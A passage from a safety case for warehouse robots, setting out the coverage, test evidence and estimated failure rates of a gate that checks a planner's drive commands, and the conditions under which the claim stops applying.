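| Coverage | Every command that needs current in the wheel motors passes through the gate, including commands from the handheld controller. |
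| Evidence | The gate missed none of 3,000 unsafe drives sampled from the warehouses where the robots will work. The robot stopped within 0.6 m after each of 300 different injected faults. The hardware rate comes from component data, and an independent assessor repeated the search back from each wheel motor. |

If the planner proposes one unsafe drive a day, a check at the upper limit of its miss rate would approve one about every 2.7 years. Hardware at the upper limit of its dangerous failure rate would fail dangerously about once in 258 years of nonstop operation. More reliable relays would therefore do little to reduce the remaining risk, while a larger test might show that the true miss rate is lower.

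The buyer can also tell when the claim stops applying. If a forklift knocks the scanner out of position, the robot should stay out of service until a technician has realigned and tested it. If the maker releases version 4.3 with a new language model in the gate, the maker has to repeat the 3,000 drives before making the same claim about the miss rate.
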